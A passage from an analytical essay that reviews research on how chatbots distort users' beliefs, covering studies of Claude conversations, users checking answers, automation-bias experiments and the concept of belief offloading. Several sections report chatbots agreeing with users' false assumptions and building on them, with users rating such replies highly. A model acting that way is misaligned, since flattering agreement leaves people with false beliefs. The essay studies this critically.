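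Errors in the other direction could be just as large. In a separate test, the small model discarded 11.7% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three distortion scales. The larger model may also have rated some severe conversations as moderate. The 96% figure wouldn't reflect these errors because it includes near matches. About 6,000 conversations were rated moderate for reality distortion. If a tenth should have been rated severe, the number of severe cases would rise by half.

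The figure for adopted beliefs is based on even less testing. The researchers revised the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of examples. They report a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%, but this accounts only for sampling error, not rating errors. They warn against treating any of their rates as precise, but the results suggest that the rate of conversations as extreme as the Bitcoin example is much closer to one in 1,000 than one in 100.

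### Higher approval and a rise over time

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to go against their own values.

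The researchers suggest that people can acquire a distorted belief without noticing. That is plausible, but the way they identified the cases could produce much of the pattern in user ratings. They treated gratitude, as in "thank you for saving the day Claude", as one sign that a user had adopted a belief, and regret as a sign that a user had acted against their values. Grateful users are more likely than regretful ones to give a thumbs up. The rating for severe potential also favours satisfied users, because the instructions describe severe cases as ones where the user rarely disagrees. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

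In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and the new models alone would probably have caused a more sudden jump. Personal topics also became more common, but that can't explain the whole increase, because rates also rose within those topics.

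The people who leave feedback may also have changed. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating its replies. Better models could also raise the rate by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 100 people leave feedback in a month, 60 of them to complain that Claude failed at a task and 5 after a distorting conversation. If improvements cut the complaints to 20, only 60 people leave feedback, and the same 5 conversations make up 8.3% of the total instead of 5%. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Signs of actual distortion also rose in the summer but fell towards the end of the year.

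### Replies that check or challenge an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people reply to a chatbot's answers in two public collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to publish, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them.

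The researchers paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs, and had a language model sort the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user's reply engaged with it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her train leaves at 23:40. Replying "Where did you find that?" counts as checking, and "The board says 23:10" counts as challenging. Asking which platform the train leaves from counts as accepting the answer, because she has moved on without questioning it.

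Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the other 71.3%. The 71.3% includes both right and wrong answers, so it is not a rate of over-reliance. Some of the challenges may also have been mistaken. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although, like the nine people in the moon quiz, that user is asking the same system that gave the answer.

The rate of questioning varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five qualifying replies, the top tenth had rates of about 71% or higher. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those about writing (5.2%). Less questioning about writing doesn't mean that the answers were better. Faulty code often fails when users run it, so they come back to complain, but they get no similar warning about a slanted paragraph.

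Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for phrases that invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts. The search flagged 31.9% of the qualifying answers, while only 1.33% included a web address. A person reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers and found that 67% of the flags were correct, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. Appeals to authority would still be about 16 times as common as web addresses.

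Users may have seen more sources than the saved records contain. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate field for sources that appeared beside an answer. Even in the Perplexity records, only 0.5% of answers contain a written web address, though Perplexity is a search assistant known for citing sources. The 1.33% figure is therefore better evidence of what the collections preserved than of what people could have clicked on.

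Users questioned answers that appealed to authority slightly more than other answers, though we might expect the opposite if such appeals discouraged questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as topic and length, the likelihood of checking rather than accepting was 18% higher for these answers than for others, and that of challenging rather than accepting was 7% higher. This doesn't show that appeals to authority make people suspicious, because chatbots may mention research more often when a subject is disputed.

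The model that sorted the replies also made errors. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels, 92% of its "challenging" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. If all the replies it wrongly labelled as accepting were really checks or challenges, the share of answers that users questioned would be about 40% instead of 28.7%. If those replies instead did not engage with the answer, the share would change much less. The researchers did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

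These conversations may not be typical either. Anthropic notes that public collections lean towards casual use, while AI companies often use their analyses to answer their own questions. People might also be more likely to publish conversations in which they caught a chatbot's mistake, which would make users look more watchful than they are.

### What the records leave out

The studies have different gaps:

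| | Liu and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Biswas and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the answer wrong? | Known, because the researchers planted the errors | A model's judgement | Not assessed |
| What did the user believe before? | Not recorded | Only what the user mentioned | Only what the user mentioned |
| What did the user believe afterwards? | Not recorded, apart from what they submitted | Only what the user mentioned | Only what the user mentioned |
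| Did the user check elsewhere? | Partly recorded | Only if the user mentioned it | Only if the user mentioned it |
| What if the user never replied? | They still submitted an answer | The conversation counts, but gives no sign of belief | The answer does not count |

The last gap is important because people often stop replying once they have what they wanted. Biswas and Lin's 489,283 pairs come from 98,007 conversations. If each conversation ended with an answer from the chatbot, the study leaves out about one answer in six, the final one in each conversation. It also leaves out every conversation that consisted of one question and one answer. If the woman reads "23:40" and closes the app, the study doesn't record whether she accepts the answer and walks to the station or checks it against the timetable.

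Estimates of how common distortion is can therefore differ enormously. Suppose that 4% of chatbot answers contain a factual error and that users question these as often as other answers. At Biswas and Lin's rate, about 2.9% of answers would be wrong and go unquestioned, which is nearly 40 times Sharma and colleagues' rate of severe conversations. The share would be lower if users question wrong answers more often than right ones. Some users who said nothing would also have already known the right answer, checked it elsewhere or not believed the chatbot. To find out how many were left with a false belief, researchers would have to contact users a few days later and ask them the question they had put to the chatbot.

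## How far automation bias explains these cases

Click logs and chat records can show that people accepted an answer, but rarely why. Automation bias is an older explanation, which researchers developed by studying pilots and other operators who work with a computer aid and can usually check it against other instruments. Someone who asks a chatbot about European culture has nothing comparable on the screen to check the answer against.

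### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored events and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment, in which half of the 80 undergraduates had the computer's help.

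The students used a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Students with the aid saw on-screen messages about these events, with instructions on what to do.

Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six it announced nothing, and a student who failed to respond made an omission error. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

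| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid showed that the six unannounced events were easy to spot. Most of the misses in the other group therefore came from having an aid that usually announced such events.

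Commission errors have no such baseline, because people can't follow an instruction they never received. But these students had little excuse for following a wrong one, since they had better evidence on the same screen and knew it was better. People who follow a chatbot on an obscure film can say that it was the best evidence they had.

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses than those without it when its announcements were correct, about 2.3 fewer when it made no announcement, and about 3.9 fewer when its instructions were wrong, for a net gain of about five.

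Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine-fire message. The pilots had been told beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

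### Why people follow the aid

One explanation is that people save effort. Aviation Today quotes Skitka and colleagues as writing that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort". The students' reports offer little support for this. Those with the aid said they found the tasks as difficult as the others did and tried just as hard. They were also no better with the joystick, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not improve their performance on the main task. However, people who have stopped glancing at a gauge may not think they are trying less.

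The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they thought it fallible. This counts against another explanation, that people treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed about 81%. They gave a similarly low estimate of how often its instructions were right.

Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka describes this as if the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but a negative correlation means they tended to make more. Doubt may have led some students to check the instructions, but a student who caught a wrong one would also have had reason to trust the aid less. The same problem affects Shaw and Nave's trust ratings.

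People may also make less effort because they share responsibility with the machine. People clap and cheer less loudly in groups than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the team. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). They answered after the flights, so some may just have been describing what they had done.

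In a second experiment by Skitka, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the screen. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Sharing responsibility may have cancelled out the benefit of having a second person watch. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which left them less time to watch.

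Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), offered an explanation based on attention. They reviewed studies of automation bias together with studies of complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little. Researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight simulator, a student might keep watching the circle because the aid would normally announce a problem elsewhere. Having to follow the circle can't explain the misses by itself, because students without the aid had to follow it too.

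This account best explains cases where people never look at the evidence. But a student could also look at the gauge, see that it contradicts the aid, and side with the aid anyway. That seems more like deference to authority, and a less crowded screen might not prevent it. Competing tasks are also a poor explanation for the reasoning puzzles, where even people with unlimited time followed most of the wrong answers they saw.

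The second experiment also compared three kinds of training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, rather than that they could, did not detectably reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no detectable effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

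### Doctors with a flawed adviser

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, that tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

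The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to get unmodified recommendations and 22 to get recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Other physicians, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
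| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores was 8.3 to 19.7 points. The scores are averages over all six cases, including the three with no planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores there by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

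The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may be due to the unmodified advice helping the doctors who received it. The researchers scored what the doctors wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

Even so, the trial resembles the flight simulator experiment more than most chatbot experiments do. The doctors had the case descriptions and knew how to interpret them, so they had a way to catch the errors. But interpreting symptoms is harder than reading a gauge, and a doctor could have weighed the evidence carefully and still found the wrong recommendation convincing.

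*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that gave some doctors help with checking the AI's advice. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

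Doctors who saw the traffic light may have scored higher without being more vigilant. A red light tells a doctor which recommendation to doubt, so deferring to the light as readily as others deferred to ChatGPT would also have raised scores. If the three models had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light might have lowered scores.

### Testing the fit

A case counts as automation bias only if the person could have consulted something else and neglected it because of the aid. The table applies this test to the main cases.

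| Case | Form of distortion | Who supplied the error | Unaided baseline? | What researchers measured | Does automation bias cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | None of the three: no generative AI | The aid | Yes, for omissions | Behaviour | Yes |
| Doctors' diagnoses | Possibly trust-driven | ChatGPT, with planted errors | No | Written diagnoses | Largely |
| Student's question about β | Trust-driven | ChatGPT | No | Belief, as he recalled it | Yes, as a commission error |
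| Reasoning puzzles | Possibly trust-driven | The chatbot, though many people make the same error alone | Yes | Answers and confidence | Partly |
| Film questions | Possibly trust-driven | The assistant | Yes | Answers and confidence | Partly |
| European culture essay | Unnoticed | ChatGPT, perhaps helped by the student's wording | No | The essay, plus her account | Partly, as an omission error |
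| Student's question about deep learning | Misleading | Probably the student, then ChatGPT | No | Belief, as she recalled it | Poorly |
| Number game | Misleading | The player, with examples from the chatbot | No | Guesses and confidence | Poorly |
| Co-writing about social media | Unnoticed | The assistant, with a planted slant | Yes | Opinions | No |
| Conversations with Claude | Mostly misleading | Often the user, with Claude's agreement | No | Signs of belief in the text | Poorly |

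Trust-driven distortion fits automation bias best. The statistics student could have consulted a textbook definition of β, but he took ChatGPT's answer instead and made errors in his assignments. This was a commission error, but he also formed a false belief, which a commission error does not require. For example, a pilot can shut down an engine on a false alarm without being convinced that it is on fire.

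Automation bias explains the puzzle and film questions less well. People who reach the tempting answer to a puzzle on their own may give the same answer as the chatbot even though it didn't lead them to check less. Most people remembered little that they could check the film answers against.

The essay on European culture differs from the omission errors in the simulator, though it resembles them in that the student did not notice what ChatGPT had left out. Students in the simulator knew which events to look for, and the aid was meant to announce all of them, so its silence suggested that nothing needed attention. The absence of a topic from an answer about European culture doesn't suggest that the topic can be ignored, because any answer of reasonable length leaves out almost everything.

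The simulator study also had a comparison group that caught nearly all the unannounced events. The business student knew little about her subject and was short of time, so she might have written an equally one-sided essay from a single library book. Calling her essay an omission error assumes that she would have looked further without the chatbot. To test this, researchers could have students write the same essay using either a chatbot or ordinary sources and compare what they leave out.

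Automation bias explains misleading distortion poorly because the user supplies the mistake. The woman who asks why the railway has cancelled the 23:40 believed there was a 23:40 train before she opened the app. Automation bias may help explain why she doesn't check the departure board afterwards, which would be an omission error, especially if she expects the assistant to point out mistakes and takes the lack of a correction as confirmation. But it doesn't explain where her mistake came from or why the assistant built on it. To explain those, we need to look at how she worded the question and how readily the model accepts false assumptions.

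In the number game, every sequence the chatbot gave fit the true rule, so players who checked more carefully would have found no errors.

Opinion shifts in co-writing resemble automation bias even less. The participants had no system to monitor, and their task had no correct answer. Their opinions could also shift even if they accepted none of the assistant's words.

### Wider accounts

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues extend the term "automation bias" to AI tools, so readers can draw on decades of research about people and machines. This helps policymakers because the report lists human oversight among the safeguards for deployed systems. An overseer who accepts whatever the system produces provides little protection, whether the system flies an aircraft or writes text.

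Using "automation bias" for all these cases can also suggest the wrong remedy. Teaching students about commission errors helped in the simulator, and similar training might help a doctor. But in the autocomplete experiment, a warning about bias did not detectably reduce the opinion shift. When a user's question contains a false assumption, having the model correct it may help more than relying on the user to be vigilant about something they already believe.

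Shaw and Nave argue that cognitive surrender goes further than automation bias because the person adopts the AI's reasoning as their own. The distinction is reasonable, since a pilot who obeys a warning light can still tell the warning from their own judgement, while someone who has read a chatbot's explanation of a puzzle may no longer be able to tell the chatbot's reasoning from theirs. But Shaw and Nave measure surrender by counting the wrong answers people follow, which is also how researchers on automation bias count commission errors.

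To tell deference from surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense, researchers could ask people later to explain an answer without the chatbot, or to say which parts of the reasoning came from it. People who had only deferred should remember relying on the chatbot, while people who had surrendered should claim more of the reasoning as their own.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, shift the focus from decisions to beliefs. They define belief offloading by three conditions:

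- **Uptake:** the AI's output is a real part of the reason why the person adopts the belief.
- **Action:** the person endorses the belief, reasons with it or acts on it.
- **Persistence:** the belief lasts and continues to guide what the person thinks and does in other situations.

In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer shops there for months and comes to identify with a "posh" group, though their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had instead compared the two stores' prices and distances, it would have taken over only the search and left the choice to the newcomer.

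None of the conditions requires the belief to be false, so the concept is easier to apply to opinions than automation bias is. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment on opinions about social media, random assignment shows that the assistant shifted opinions across the group, so some participants must meet the condition of uptake. They need not have been aware of the influence, since Guingrich and colleagues allow for people who feel that they reached a belief independently.

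It is less certain that participants acted on a new belief. They wrote posts that favoured the assistant's side and then endorsed that side in a survey. Guingrich and colleagues describe people who take up a belief and then act on it, but here the writing came before the survey and may have produced the opinion. The survey answer counts as an endorsement, although it required no sacrifice. A stronger test would be whether people who wrote with the critical assistant then spent less time on social media.

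The survey came straight after the writing, so it cannot show whether the beliefs persisted. Guingrich and colleagues are inconsistent about whether belief offloading requires persistence. Their formal definition requires uptake, action and persistence, but they later write that uptake and action may already be enough, with persistence marking the point where the belief becomes stable. The experiment probably found some belief offloading if uptake and action are enough, but it cannot establish any if persistence is also required.

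Belief offloading is also hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A student who understands Kant because of a good lecture, uses the ideas in an essay and remembers them for years would meet all three conditions if the lecturer were an AI. Guingrich and colleagues try to separate offloading from learning from other people on the grounds that the AI frames a claim in a way the person would not have come up with alone, but good teachers do that too. The concept can describe how a belief came to depend on AI, but researchers still need a separate test of whether the belief is false or slanted.

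The two concepts can overlap. Guingrich and colleagues list automation bias as a risk when a manager adopts an AI system's ranking of job applicants. The manager may at first fail to check individual rankings, and later judge applicants by the system's criteria even when the system is switched off. Automation bias describes the failure to check better than it describes the later change in how the manager judges applicants.

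### How often the system is wrong

The amount of harm depends on how often a system is wrong as well as on how readily people follow it. A simple count of the errors people accept is:

accepted errors = answers consulted × share of answers that are wrong × follow rate for wrong answers

Suppose people consult 1,000 answers from each of these invented assistants:

| Assistant | Wrong answers | Follow rate for wrong answers | Accepted errors |
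|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong, and users are wary | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| More accurate, and users are just as wary | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| More accurate, but users have relaxed | 50 | 90% | 45 |

In the last row, users have lost most of their wariness, which cancels only part of the improvement. The amount it can cancel is limited because a follow rate can't exceed 100%. If people already follow 80% of wrong answers, that rate can rise by at most a quarter of its current value. Any improvement that removes more than a fifth of the errors will then reduce the number of wrong answers they follow, provided they consult the same number of answers.

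If the more accurate assistant leads people to consult 5,000 answers instead of 1,000, users who have become less careful would accept 225 errors. They would also get thousands more right answers, so telling whether they are worse off would still require comparing their results with unaided work.

The flight simulator experiment gives a rough example of a break-even point. Students gave about 0.13 more correct responses for each event the aid handled correctly and about 0.52 fewer for each event on which it failed. The aid failed on 12% of events. If the mix of failures and the students' behaviour stayed the same, it would stop helping once it failed on about 20%.

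An experiment with radiologists shows how much the accuracy of suggestions matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

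With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced radiologists would lose about 18 correct ratings per 100 mammograms compared with getting right suggestions every time (0.30 × 59.9). If 3% were wrong and they responded in the same way, they would lose about 1.8. Even if they became more complacent and misread every mammogram with a wrong suggestion, they would lose only 2.4. But the small average loss would not help the patients whose mammograms were misread, because nobody would catch the errors.

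It is harder to establish whether rarer errors make people less vigilant, though the idea is plausible and long-standing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. As a machine does more, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when needed. People who have always left a task to AI may never learn enough to spot its mistakes.

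Comparing experiments does not settle whether people are more cautious when errors are more frequent. Students in the simulator followed 65% of wrong instructions when only about 6% of instructions were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first study, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers. The people given more wrong answers were no more cautious, but the tasks were very different, and people can respond to an error rate only if they notice the errors.

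In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a model's record mattered mainly when students saw the correct answers. But each record was either entirely correct or entirely wrong, so the result is little help in comparing a model that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time.

People may become alert only to the kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the researchers only told the others that it might fail. Those who had seen misses later made fewer omission errors but were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a chatbot user who has caught an invented reference may start checking references but remain just as likely to accept a slanted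 summary.
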